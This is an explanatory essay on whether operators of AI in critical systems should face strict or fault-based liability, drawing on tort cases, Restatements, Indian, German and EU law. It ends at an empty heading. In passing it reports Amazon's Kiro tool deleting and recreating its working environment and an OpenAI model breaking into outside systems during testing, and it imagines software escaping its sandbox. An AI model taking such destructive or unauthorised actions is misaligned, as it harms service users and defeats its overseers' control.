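# Strict or fault-based liability for operators of AI in critical systems

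## Who operates AI in critical systems and what liability means

Liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm. When an AI system helps to run a power grid, a hospital or a payment network and the service fails, people lose electricity, treatment or money, and courts and legislators have to decide who owes them compensation and on what conditions. The three main options are to make the organisation that runs the AI system pay whether or not it was careless, to make it pay only if it was careless, or to make the firm that built the system pay. In the United States, no statute yet makes that choice for AI in general. Prindle, in *Liability and Risk Management*, a legal guide last updated in February 2026, expects courts to handle AI harms for the immediate future through tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which is made mostly by judges.

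### Operators, developers and critical systems

An operator is an organisation that runs an AI system as part of a service it provides, such as an electricity company that uses AI to manage its lines. A developer is an organisation that trains or builds the system and supplies it. Many legal texts use other words for these roles. In the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, the operator is a "deployer" and the developer a "provider". The Act also uses the word "operator", but its definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors, so a European text about the duties of "operators" may also apply to developers. A company that builds an AI system for its own use and puts it into service under its own name is both a provider and a deployer. A 2024 framework from the US Department of Homeland Security similarly separates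 AI developers from the owners and operators of infrastructure, according to the catalogue entry in HSDL's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*.

The "developer" of an AI system is often several firms. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) describe the usual chain for AI agents (software that plans and carries out tasks with some independence). A model provider supplies the underlying language model, an agent provider builds a product on top of it, and a customer uses the product. The customer may never deal with the model provider.

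A critical system is a service whose failure harms many people at once, such as power, water, transport, hospitals, telecoms or payments. European regulators use a narrower category. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance covers AI that serves as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, because its failure "could put people's lives and health at risk". This includes AI that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic, but not AI that forecasts electricity demand, because other equipment handles the grid's core safety functions. The Commission also excludes a tool that forecasts imbalances on the grid, while accepting that its errors could mislead the companies that rely on it and destabilise the supply. A liability rule based on this list would therefore miss some of the ways AI could contribute to a blackout.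 The list triggers safety duties and doesn't determine who compensates whom. According to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*, those duties start on 2 December 2027, after a postponement in July 2026.

AI already does routine work in such services. The California Independent System Operator manages most of the state's transmission grid and coordinates reliability across much of the western United States. Owners of power plants and lines send it about 700 new requests a day to take equipment out of service, and a badly timed approval can leave the grid short of capacity. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that a group of AI agents now analyses more than 500 next-day requests each night in under eight minutes and flags anomalies for human reviewers, who make the decisions. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the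 software, and the published results cover speed but do not include an error rate.

New York's regulator has less of an overview. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that the state's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry in September 2026 into how utilities use AI, and gave electric, gas and water companies 60 days to list every use. Some uses are already public. *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of coverage by the trade outlet Utility Dive, mentions models that predict outages, analysis of drone data to manage vegetation, and Consolidated Edison's efforts to find faulty equipment before it affects customers. Among American hospitals, 71 percent used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024, for instance to give patients a risk score, according to the US health department's office for technology policy (ASTP,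 2025).

### What a victim has to prove

The ordinary rule for careless harm is negligence, also known as fault-based liability. Under it, as Prindle sets out, the claimant has to prove four things:

- Duty: the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care.
- Breach: the defendant fell short of that care.
- Causation: the breach actually led to the injury, and in a reasonably foreseeable way.
- Damage: the claimant suffered an injury or loss.

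A claimant must prove every element of negligence to recover anything. Negligence is also the standard that applies to most operators today, since American courts usually ask whether a provider used reasonable care when its service causes harm, according to Gabison and Xian. They suggest that an operator of AI agents could be negligent by choosing an agent without proper checks or by failing to supervise it once it is at work.

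How much care is reasonable? The best-known answer comes from a sunken barge. In January 1944 a tug's crew, working in New York Harbor, readjusted the mooring lines of a barge, the *Anna C*, and soon afterwards she broke loose, struck a tanker whose propeller holed her, and went down with her cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. To decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too, Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, weighed three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner was at fault if

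B < P × L

that is, if the precaution cost less than the harm one should expect without it. Judge Hand put no figures into the formula. He argued from the short winter days and the wartime bustle of the harbour that an attendant should have been on board during working hours, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

The case also shows that carelessness creates liability only for harm that care would have prevented. In Hand's view, an attendant on board could not have kept the barge from breaking loose, because the tug's crew would have ignored any protest about the lines. But he could have noticed the leak and called for help from two nearby tugs with pumps. His absence therefore counted as a cause of the sinking but not of the breakaway.

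Most precautions reduce a danger without removing it, but Hand's formula reads as though they remove it altogether. For a power grid, the formula should be adjusted to compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents.

Suppose a grid company lets an AI agent reroute power between its lines without waiting for a human to approve each change, which goes a step further than CAISO's arrangement. The agent saves the company 2.5 million dollars a year, but each year there is a 2 percent chance that it causes a blackout in which other people lose 200 million dollars. A precaution, such as an independent check on every large rerouting, would cost 1.5 million dollars a year and reduce the chance to 1 percent.

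| | Yearly chance of a blackout | Expected harm to others per year |
|---|---|---|
| Without the precaution | 2% | $4 million |
| With the precaution | 1% | $2 million |

The precaution costs $1.5 million and reduces expected harm by $2 million. It passes the Hand test, so a company that failed to take the precaution would breach its duty of care.

Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove fault. The defendant pays for harm that its activity caused, however careful it was, so the grid company would owe compensation for a blackout caused by its AI agent even with the independent check in place. The claimant must still prove causation and damage. American courts reserve strict liability for particular fields, including abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which remain highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care.

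Strict liability normally leaves the defendant some defences, such as an extraordinary storm or the deliberate act of a stranger. Absolute liability is strict liability with few or no such defences. If a hacker took control of the grid company's AI agent and used it to cut off a city, the company might escape liability under a strict rule with the usual defences, but would be liable under an absolute one. Writers do not always distinguish the two terms, so it helps to check which defences a proposal would allow. Even absolute liability requires a link between the defendant's activity and the harm, so the company would not be liable for a blackout that began and ended in a neighbouring company's network.

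Product liability applies to whoever made or sold a product. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. According to Gabison and Xian, American law recognises three kinds of defect: in the design, in the manufacture of a particular item, and in the warnings or instructions. A developer that knew its grid software became unreliable in icy weather and left this out of the manual would risk a claim over the warnings. Product liability is only partly strict, although lawyers usually class it as strict. For a design defect, courts may compare the product with alternative designs that already existed, which comes close to asking whether the maker took reasonable care.

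It is also unsettled whether an AI system is a product. Courts traditionally treated software as a service unless it came inside a physical product, so strict liability did not apply to most software. Prindle sees this changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot app, a federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product, and in 2024 the European Union explicitly extended its product liability rules to software. But Gabison and Xian suggest that the more independently an AI agent acts, the more it resembles someone performing a service, and the better negligence may suit it. The classification can decide whether a victim suing the developer has to prove that the system was defective or that the developer was careless.

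### What may stay unknown after a failure

So far the facts of the accident have been clear, but with AI they often will not be. People may not know whether the AI system caused the failure. They may know that it did, but not which of the firms behind it was at fault. Or they may not know why the model acted as it did.

The AI's role in a failure can itself be disputed, as happened after an interruption at Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, according to Reuters, that the business had suffered a 13-hour interruption the previous December after engineers let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, make certain changes, and the tool deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. The interruption was small, affecting a single tool for tracking costs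 in one region, and Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the problem. The two accounts overlap, because Amazon did not deny that AI tools were involved, though it called their involvement a coincidence in a statement quoted by The Decoder. It argued that the engineer had wider permissions than expected and that any other tool could have done the same damage.

Both things can be true, and a court can accept that one event had two causes. The wording of a liability rule could still make the case depend on this dispute. If a statute made companies pay for harm "caused by an AI system", a victim would have to prove that Kiro caused the harm. The victim wouldn't have to prove this if the statute instead covered harm caused by running the service.

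On a power grid, it can be unclear even whether the AI agent caused the failure. If the agent reroutes power on a hot afternoon and a line fails ten minutes later, the line might have failed anyway.

It can be hard to tell which firm was at fault because several organizations help build and test these systems. In the 2025 pilot of CAISO's outage software, according to Latitude Media, OATI's engineers adapted the models and trained them on CAISO's past outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures, and CAISO's grid operators then tested the agents one by one. If such a system made a seriously wrong recommendation, the fault might lie with the underlying model, OATI's adaptation, CAISO's records, the testing, or the reviewer who approved the recommendation. Responsibility is also divided in hospitals, three-quarters of which told ASTP that more than one body was accountable for evaluating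 their predictive AI.

An operator may be unable to explain why its AI acted as it did. An expert quoted by Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, said that few utilities could reconstruct afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. An opinion piece in Utility Dive gives the example of an AI network security tool that cuts 10,000 events a day to 500 alerts, and says most utilities could not explain why it dismissed the other 9,500. These are individual specialists' judgements, not survey results, and Khuhro maintains that software made for the grid can trace and explain every answer. If the expert is right, though, a utility with no record of what its AI did may also be unable to show whether the AI played any part in a failure.

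Any of the three kinds of doubt can defeat a negligence claim. If nobody can tell which firm was careless, each can blame the others. The claimant will also struggle to show which precaution would have stopped the model from acting as it did if nobody can tell why it did so. Even then, a court might well find it careless to run such a system with no records or supervision at all.

Strict liability for operators removes two of these obstacles from the victim's path. The victim of the blackout need only show that the grid company's activity caused it, not whether the grid company, the agent provider or the model provider made the mistake, or what went on inside the model. Once the victim has been compensated, the firms may still argue over these questions among themselves, because the operator may want to recover its money from a supplier. Prindle advises companies to look at the indemnity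 clauses in their contracts for that reason.

Under strict liability, as under negligence, a victim must prove that the grid company's activity caused the blackout, unless the legislature also changes the rules of proof. Making operators pay "regardless of cause" would be a much larger change than making them pay "regardless of fault", because the grid company would have to compensate people even for blackouts that its AI agent had nothing to do with.

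## The case for making operators pay without proof of fault

Supporters of strict liability argue that operators who choose to take a risk and profit from it should also pay for the accidents that their precautions fail to prevent. A grid company that hands switching decisions to an AI agent, for example, chooses the risk and keeps the money it saves. Courts and legislatures have long applied this reasoning to dangers such as reservoirs, dynamite and gas pipes. Much of the dispute is about whether AI in critical systems resembles these dangers closely enough to justify the same rule.

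### *Rylands v Fletcher* and its exceptions

In the 1860s John Rylands, a mill owner in Lancashire, hired contractors to build a reservoir. The water burst through an abandoned mine shaft, flooded Thomas Fletcher's nearby coal mines and left them unusable. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) describes Rylands as not at fault, but the House of Lords held him liable in 1868. Under the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, people who bring onto their land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" keep it there at their own risk. The Lords confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, which English judges now mostly take to mean uses that create an unusually high risk.

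Judges soon began to excuse some defendants. One excuse is an act of God, a natural event so extreme that nobody could reasonably have guarded against it. In *Nichols v Marsland* (1876) exceptional rain burst the banks of a landowner's ornamental lakes and the flood swept away four bridges, but the landowner owed nothing. Another is the act of a stranger. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913) an intruder deliberately made a fourth-floor washroom overflow, ruining a dealer's books two floors below. The building's manager did not have to pay, partly because an intruder had caused the flood and partly because an ordinary washroom is not especially dangerous.

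Statutory authority is the exception that matters most for critical systems. If Parliament has ordered an activity, the company carrying it out is liable only for carelessness. When a water main burst in *Green v Chelsea Waterworks Co* (1894), the company escaped liability because an Act of Parliament obliged it to keep the main full of water under pressure.

English courts have since narrowed the rule further. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), a council's water pipe to a block of flats leaked unnoticed, washed away an embankment and left a gas main unsupported. The gas company wanted the council to pay for the repairs without proof of fault. The House of Lords refused, because piping water to flats is an ordinary use of land and not exceptionally dangerous. Someone harmed by a utility's failure in England would therefore get little help from *Rylands* today, whether or not AI played a part.

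### Dynamite and the American Restatements

American courts developed strict liability mainly through cases about blasting. From 1893, New York required owners to prove carelessness if a neighbour's blasting cracked their building, unless the blast had thrown rocks or other material onto the property. The state's highest court ended that rule in *Spano v. Perini Corp.* (1969), which appears in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*. Contractors digging a tunnel had set off 194 sticks of dynamite in one day, 125 feet from a garage in Brooklyn, and wrecked it. The owner did not try to prove carelessness. The court decided that anyone who blasts must pay for damage to neighbouring property without proof of fault, as most other states already required.

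The garage owner still had to prove causation. The trial court heard evidence only about the damage and its cause, and the contractors kept disputing the cause on appeal. Maine's highest court also required proof of causation in *Dyer v. Maine Drilling*, another case in the Open Casebook collection. It adopted strict liability but sent the case back for trial because the parties still disagreed about whether the blasting had damaged the Dyers' property.

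The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and academics, summarises case law of this kind in its Restatements. Courts are free to ignore a Restatement, but often follow it. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1977, lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

- how high the risk is of harm to people, land or belongings
- how great the harm is likely to be
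- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage
- how unsuitable the activity is for the place where it happens
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

A court weighs the factors together, and an activity need not meet all of them. In *Arlington Forest Associates v. Exxon Corp* (1991), a federal court in Virginia borrowed a rationale from an earlier West Virginia case, that the law tolerates the dangerous activity but the company "must pay its way by insuring the public against the injury it causes".

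The Restatement (Third) reduced the six factors to two conditions. Under section 20 (reproduced by Lewis & Clark Law School), the activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The activity's value to the community is no longer a factor, which helps the case for strict liability for AI operators, because hardly anyone would say that the dangers of a power grid outweigh its value.

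Neither list rests on a general theory of when people should pay without fault. Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, quotes the drafters' admission that American law has "a range of specific strict-liability doctrines" and no single rule. Supporters of strict liability for AI operators must therefore argue by analogy to the existing cases or from the reasons behind them.

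### Absolute liability in India and utility liability in Germany

India's Supreme Court went much further than *Rylands* in *M.C. Mehta v Union of India* (1987). The judgment followed a leak of oleum, a fuming form of sulphuric acid, from a Delhi factory in December 1985, a year after the gas leak at Bhopal had killed thousands of people. The judges declined to apply a nineteenth-century English rule, with its exceptions, to modern industry. They made any enterprise that carries on a hazardous or inherently dangerous activity absolutely liable for the resulting harm, even if a storm or a saboteur caused the accident. They reasoned that only the enterprise has the resources to discover and guard against the hazards, and that if it wants to operate for profit, it should treat the cost of accidents as an overhead. They also wanted damages to rise with the size and wealth of the enterprise, so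 that they would act as a deterrent.

The same court later held an electricity supplier liable without fault. In *M.P. Electricity Board v Shail Kumari* (2002), a man cycling home at night along a flooded road hit a live wire and died. The board blamed someone who had tapped the supply to steal power. The court still made the board pay, reasoning that a supplier of something as dangerous as electricity takes on the risk.

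Germany reached a similar result by legislation. Its civil code contains almost no strict liability, as Shavell points out, so the legislature adds it for particular dangers. Under section 2 of the Liability Act (*Haftpflichtgesetz*), the operator of a power line, pipeline or similar installation pays without proof of fault if the electricity, gas, steam or liquid coming from it kills or injures someone or damages property. Force majeure, the continental counterpart of an act of God, is a defence, except where a power line has fallen down. The Act caps compensation at a lump sum of 600,000 euros for each person killed or injured and generally at 300,000 euros for damage to property.

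This rule is probably the closest existing model for strict liability in critical systems. It holds the operator liable whether a worn insulator, a tired engineer or an AI agent brought the line down. But it covers harm done by electricity, not harm caused by power cuts. A separate German regulation keeps liability for power cuts based on fault, although it presumes that the network company was at fault until the company proves otherwise. If an AI agent overloaded a line until it fell on a passing car, the driver could rely on strict liability, but a factory that stood idle because the same agent had switched off its district could not.

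### Why the operator should bear the loss

The oldest argument for strict liability is that whoever profits from a risk should bear it. Askeland (2025), in *Basis of Liability for Damage to Property Caused by Artificial Intelligence*, traces this idea to a maxim of Roman law and also argues on economic grounds that a business that can cause damage without paying for it is a free rider, because the price of its product leaves out part of the cost. The argument is simpler for a private company that uses AI to cut its wage bill than for a city-owned water company or a charitable hospital, where the savings may go to the same public that bears the risk. Even then, the savings are spread thinly over everyone while an accident may ruin a few people, and compensation would spread their loss in the same way.

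Victims also have difficulty investigating accidents. Askeland imagines an AI-steered drone that drops a heavy load on a greenhouse and does 200,000 kroner of damage. Many people worked on the software, and the greenhouse's owner has practically no chance of proving that any of them was careless, so under a fault rule the owner bears the loss. Askeland quotes Christiane Wendehorst, a member of the expert group that advised the European Commission in 2019, who wrote that AI's autonomy and opacity may create "exactly the kind of difficulties strict liability is designed to overcome".

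In the drone case, the cause of the damage to the greenhouse is clear. After a blackout, the parties may dispute the AI agent's role, and Buiten and Pullen (2022), in *Towards a Liability Framework for AI in Europe*, regard proving such a link as the main difficulty for people harmed by AI. The argument from opacity therefore fully supports strict liability only where the cause is clear but fault is uncertain.

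A new technology may have no agreed standard of care. Open Casebook's *Strict Liability* gives the example of riding in a hot-air balloon soon after its invention. Nobody could yet say what a careful balloonist would do, and perhaps the careful thing was to stay on the ground. A judge deciding whether a utility properly supervised its AI agent in 2026 would also have little settled practice to go by. Under strict liability, the court would not need to decide whether the supervision was adequate.

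The operator is also easy to find. People who lose power know which company bills them for electricity, but they have probably never heard of the firm that supplied its agent or the one that trained the underlying model. Buiten and Pullen add that liability gives operators a reason to monitor the system closely and keep it up to date, both of which are under their control.

Finally, some harm remains after every sensible precaution. The grid company in the earlier example would still cause 2 million dollars of expected harm a year with its independent check in place. Other people bear that harm under negligence, so the company can ignore it when deciding whether to use the agent on the grid at all, whereas under strict liability the company must weigh it.

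These arguments concern incentives and who can best bear a loss. Tilley makes a moral argument in *Just Strict Liability* that even reasonable people wrong others when they hand a task that calls for human care to a thing that cannot care, such as dynamite or AI. This is persuasive for a hospital that lets software decide which patients a nurse checks first. It applies less well to a power grid, because customers never expected personal care from the equipment that routes their electricity.

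### Proposals to apply the rule to AI

The most detailed plan came from the European Parliament. It cannot formally propose EU laws, so in October 2020 it sent the Commission a complete draft regulation and asked it to propose the law. The draft placed strict liability on both "frontend" and "backend" operators of "high-risk" AI systems, and an annex was to list those systems and the critical sectors that use them. A frontend operator has some control over the risk of running the system and benefits from its use. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support, so it also has some control over the risk. A victim could have claimed full compensation from either. On a power grid, these would often be the utility and its software supplier, so some of the liability would have fallen on firms that most people would call developers.

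Under the draft, an operator of a high-risk AI system could not have avoided liability by showing that it had been diligent or that the AI had acted on its own. Force majeure was the main defence. For other AI systems, the draft kept fault-based liability but presumed fault, so the operator would have had to prove that it had taken due care.

The draft also required insurance and capped the compensation. Operators of high-risk systems would have owed at most 2 million euros for death or injury, and at most 1 million for damage to property or for serious intangible harm that led to a provable economic loss. Victims of the same incident would have had to share these sums. Those limits might be adequate when a delivery robot runs someone over. But if an AI agent blacked out a city and caused losses of 200 million, the victims would have recovered less than 3 million in total. The Parliament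 was right to make the operator liable for such an accident, but its cap would have left the public with almost all of the loss.

The Commission did not take up the plan. According to Askeland, its consultations revealed a fear that strict liability would slow innovation, and in 2022 it proposed a fault-based directive with easier rules of proof. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw that proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement.

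In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini (2025) tried to revive strict liability. The study compares four options: dropping the Commission's directive, keeping it as drafted, turning it into a clear fault rule for high-risk AI, and replacing fault with strict liability for high-risk AI. Bertolini prefers strict liability, then the clear fault rule, and ranks the directive as drafted last because it would preserve most of the present uncertainty and block later reform. Under strict liability, a single operator, whoever controls the system and benefits economically from it, would pay the victim and could then recover money from other firms in the supply chain.

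Bertolini argues for strict liability because victims would be more likely to get compensation, and with less litigation. The argument doesn't depend on liability making products safer. The study finds no evidence that forty years of European product liability increased spending on safety, and credits safety regulation and companies' concern for their reputations instead. Bertolini also expects that making a single operator responsible would remove causal uncertainty. It would remove doubt about which firm made the mistake, but not about whether the AI system played any part.

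Norway would not need a new statute to make operators pay without proof of fault. Since a 1905 case about a water pipeline, its courts have held businesses strictly liable when a risk is constant, typical of the business and extraordinary for the person it harms. Askeland argues that damage AI causes to business property fits this rule well, especially because Norwegian judges have often treated technical failure as a ground for strict liability. The argument is mostly about software makers, but its conclusion extends to the use of AI, and Askeland reports that Anne Marie Frøseth reached a similar view in an article about AI users.

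Other Norwegian scholars disagree. Trine-Lise Wilhelmsen favours a demanding fault rule for damage to business property, and the Supreme Court gave that side some support in 2019. The seat of an exercise bike had broken in a gym and injured someone, and the court found the risk too ordinary for strict liability. Askeland replies that one decision for a defendant is a weak reason to abandon a century of case law. A large blackout would also be far more extraordinary than a broken bike seat, though a small blackout might not be.

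In the United States, the proposals are mostly articles by legal academics. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that AI is abnormally dangerous because even its creators admit they do not know what it can do. Desai (2026), in The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI*, similarly argues that a victim's lawyer could use AI companies' own admissions in court, since they now describe the extraordinary risks of their models in public documents, including Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. Desai has in mind a company that loses control of software it meant to keep in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other computers.

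In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) would let victims claim the full amount from either the company that hosts an advanced model or the company that uses it, such as a utility that runs an AI agent on a rented model. Henson and Desai, by contrast, write mainly about the firms that build AI. Their arguments help to show that AI is dangerous enough for strict liability, but not that a utility or a hospital should be the one to pay.

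### How well AI fits the existing tests

Buiten and Pullen doubt that AI generally remains highly dangerous when people use it with reasonable care, because the alternative is often a human who makes more mistakes. If an AI agent caused half as many blackouts as the dispatchers it replaced, it would be odd to call only the agent abnormally dangerous. Doing so could also cause harm, since a utility might keep the riskier human system to avoid strict liability.

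Porcaro's main example is an OpenAI model that broke into outside systems during testing in July 2026. By Porcaro's account, the company had tested the model with few safeguards and failed to notice its own role for nearly a week, so a victim might well win that case by proving carelessness. The example therefore doesn't settle whether AI is abnormally dangerous. Showing that would take accidents that happened despite good safeguards, or at least a convincing estimate of how often such accidents will happen.

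Supporters have a better reply, which compares AI with employees and does not depend on AI being more dangerous than people. An employer normally has to pay for an employee's careless mistake at work, however well it chose and supervised the employee. If a dispatcher carelessly switches off the wrong line, the grid company is liable. If an AI agent makes the same mistake, there may be no careless person the company has to answer for, so replacing the dispatcher could reduce the company's liability without making anyone safer. The European Commission's 2019 expert group recommended treating such a system like a human helper. The operator would then pay when its AI performs worse than it should, but not for every accident, so the comparison with employees only partly supports strict liability.

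Supporters of strict liability can also define the dangerous activity more narrowly. Using AI is not dangerous in itself, since a hospital may use it to write letters. Letting software act on a live power grid without human approval is a different activity, and one error can affect a million homes. The Parliament's proposed list of high-risk systems followed this approach.

A second difficulty is that courts developed the doctrine for physical harm. Section 20 is expressly limited to such harm, and Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally not covered financial loss or stolen data. If a blackout stopped a patient's ventilator, the family could point to physical harm. A restaurant could perhaps claim for its spoiled food, but the evening's lost takings are economic loss, for which American courts often refuse compensation even when the defendant was careless. Porcaro expects that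 judges might stretch the doctrine where a computer failure leads to injury or property damage. That could cover part of the harm from power, water and hospital failures, but very little of the harm from a payment failure, which may not be physical.

The exemption for activities in common usage is a harder obstacle to strict liability, and it can apply to utilities even when they don't use AI. According to Shavell, the Restatement (Third) treats an activity as common if "a large fraction of the people in the community" take part in it, or if it is pervasive there even though only one company carries it out. Electric wires and gas pipes run everywhere, so their operators can claim the exemption. American courts have also treated operating a dam and transporting hazardous substances as common usage. AI is becoming common too, as its spread through American hospitals suggests. Desai responds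 that a rogue AI that most people cannot obtain is not in common use. That argument may work against a laboratory, but not against a utility running software that its competitors also buy.

A plaintiff could again describe the activity narrowly, as autonomous control of a grid, which is still uncommon. Courts have some freedom here and have disagreed, for example, about whether spraying pesticides is common. But if autonomous control spread, operators would gain the exemption for common activities just as accidents became more frequent.

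Shavell considers this a reason to abolish the condition. If strict liability is right for the only person in a town who does something dangerous, it cannot become wrong because a hundred neighbours start doing it too. According to Shavell, no other country limits strict liability in this way, and the advisers who drafted the first Restatement in 1938 devised the condition rather than finding it in the case law. This is a strong argument for changing the law, but it gives less help to a victim in court now, because American judges apply the condition.

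Courts require proof of fault for familiar dangers partly because those dangers are often useful. In *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015), a ram knocked down an 82-year-old farmer in Washington state and broke his sternum, shoulder and five ribs. The farmer asked the court to make all owners of rams strictly liable. The judges refused, citing the older Restatement's view that a ram's dangerous temper is inseparable from its usefulness for breeding. A utility could similarly argue that the independence that makes an AI agent hard to control also makes it useful. Supporters of strict liability would answer that usefulness is a reason to permit the agent but doesn't determine who should pay for the damage. Cities use blasting to dig tunnels, for example, and courts generally still hold blasters strictly liable for the harm they cause.

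The remaining obstacle is public duty, an American doctrine similar to statutory authority. The Restatement (Second) exempts public officials and common carriers, such as railways, from strict liability when the law requires them to carry on a dangerous activity. The Restatement (Third) extends this exemption to anyone acting under a legal obligation. The reasoning is that a business that may not refuse a risk should not have to insure everyone against it. Many utilities can invoke the exemption because they must serve every customer in their area. Courts can also reach the same result by applying the ordinary factors in section 520, as the Court of Appeals of Washington (1981) did when it declined to hold a utility strictly liable.

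The best reply is that the law obliges the utility to supply electricity but not to use an AI agent. English judges have long distinguished between what a company must do and what it may do. In *Charing Cross Electricity Supply Co v Hydraulic Power Co* (1914), high-pressure water mains burst under London's streets and damaged electric cables. The water company had statutory permission to lay its mains but no duty to keep them under pressure, and its Act preserved claims for nuisance, so it had to pay without proof of fault. By analogy, a utility that chooses to use an AI agent to save money should be liable without proof of fault for damage the agent causes. The reply will weaken if regulators start to require AI, or if grids become too complicated to run without it, because the agent would then be part of how the utility performs its duty.

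The exception itself is also open to question, because a utility with a duty to serve everyone can usually recover its costs from everyone and so is unusually well placed to spread a loss. The Indian court did not excuse the electricity board even though statute had given it the job of supplying power, and the German legislature wrote its rule specifically for installations of this kind. In both countries, the supplier must compensate even though its service is public. An American legislature could make the same choice by statute, drop the common-usage condition, and decide which economic losses to include.

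## The case for making operators pay only when they were careless

Negligence is the ordinary rule in American law, so a legislature would need a reason to make operators strictly liable instead. Defenders of negligence argue that it already gives operators reason to take every sensible precaution, without making them pay for accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented. They add that judges work out case by case what careful use of a new technology involves. The best-known judicial defence of negligence for dangerous activities is in Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid (1990), a case about a chemical leak from a railway car.

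### The chemical spill in *Indiana Harbor*

On 2 January 1979 the manufacturer American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of liquid acrylonitrile into a tank car at its Louisiana plant (Posner, 1990, *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company*). The chemical, used to make acrylic fibres and plastics, is flammable and highly toxic. The car began to leak in a freight yard in suburban Chicago, where a local railroad, the Indiana Harbor Belt, was due to transfer it to another train. The first judgment in the case, the Northern District of Illinois' *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987), reports that between 2,000 and 4,000 gallons spilled and about 3,000 people were evacuated. The state ordered the railroad to clean up, which cost nearly 1 million dollars, and the railroad sued Cyanamid for the money.

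The trial judge held Cyanamid strictly liable, mainly because the yard lay next to people's homes. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge known for applying economics to law, reversed the decision. Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, quotes the opinion at length. Posner gave priority to one of the six factors in the Restatement's test for abnormally dangerous activities, namely whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. If people can avoid an activity's hazards by being careful, negligence works and "there is no need to switch to strict liability".

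Posner thought strict liability was useful where care cannot prevent an accident. A company that must pay even for unavoidable accidents has a reason to move the activity somewhere safer, do less of it or stop. He saw no need for that incentive here, because acrylonitrile does not corrode steel and so the leak was not an inherent result of shipping it. Somebody had been careless with the rail car, and a well-maintained one had a negligible risk of spilling. Rerouting the traffic would not obviously help either, because American railways meet in big cities and a detour might mean a longer journey over worse track.

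The same reasoning can apply to an AI agent on a power grid. If proper testing, narrow permissions and an independent check make a blackout extremely unlikely, a rule that punishes operators for skipping those steps will prevent nearly all the harm. Sykes confirms that both rules lead companies to take the precautions that are worth their cost, provided courts set the standard of care correctly and award full damages. But Posner's argument depends on care almost removing the danger, as it does with tank cars. The grid company's independent check only halved its risk, so Posner's reasoning would favour strict liability there.

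Sykes thinks Posner was wrong on this last point, and the correction helps the case for negligence. A large remaining risk makes the choice of rule very important, because somebody has to bear the loss, but it doesn't show that the operator should bear it. Victims can also reduce harm. A frozen-food warehouse can buy a generator, and it has less reason to do so if the grid company must pay for everything that thaws. A court could reduce a careless warehouse's compensation, but it could hardly judge whether the owner had stored too much frozen food in a district with an unreliable supply.

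The argument from victims' precautions supports negligence for many commercial losses but has little force for most injuries, because some victims can protect themselves better than others. Sykes accepts that strict liability is easier to defend where victims would not change their behaviour anyway, and gives the example of a New Yorker whose vegetable garden was trampled after a balloon landed in it. A hospital patient can do about as little as that gardener to guard against a faulty AI system. A factory can do a good deal, and a bank that depends on a payment network can at least arrange a second one.

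The proceedings after Posner's ruling count against the argument that negligence was enough. The case went back to the trial court, where the railroad asked for judgment on its negligence claim without a full trial. Cyanamid offered some evidence that debris on the track or vandals might have damaged the car, and the court refused the railroad's request. Several companies had handled the car, and Sykes points out that a victim in that position may recover nothing under negligence even when it is clear that one of them was at fault. The several firms behind an AI agent create the same problem.

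Posner also distinguished an earlier Washington state case, *Siegler v. Kuhlman*, in which the court imposed strict liability after a petrol tanker exploded. The explosion could destroy any evidence of carelessness, whereas the leak near Chicago left the tank car intact. By this reasoning, a utility that kept no records of what its agent did has a much weaker claim to be judged by a fault rule than one that can reconstruct the agent's actions, because the records can be examined for evidence of carelessness, as Cyanamid's tank car could.

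*Indiana Harbor* is also a weaker precedent for accidents that hurt the public than its fame suggests. The railroad knew what was in the car and charged for handling it, so Sykes would have dismissed the strict liability claim on the simpler ground that the railroad had accepted the risk. People who live near a substation have made no such agreement. Bogus (2023), in *Why Indiana Harbor Is the Worst Torts Decision in American History*, criticizes the opinion's logic and argues that it has led courts to avoid classifying activities as abnormally dangerous, even when businesses impose high risks on others. Sykes also finds the reasoning unconvincing but calls the result sensible. Because neither rule has a clear advantage, Sykes would keep the ordinary rule of negligence.

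### How judges build a standard of care

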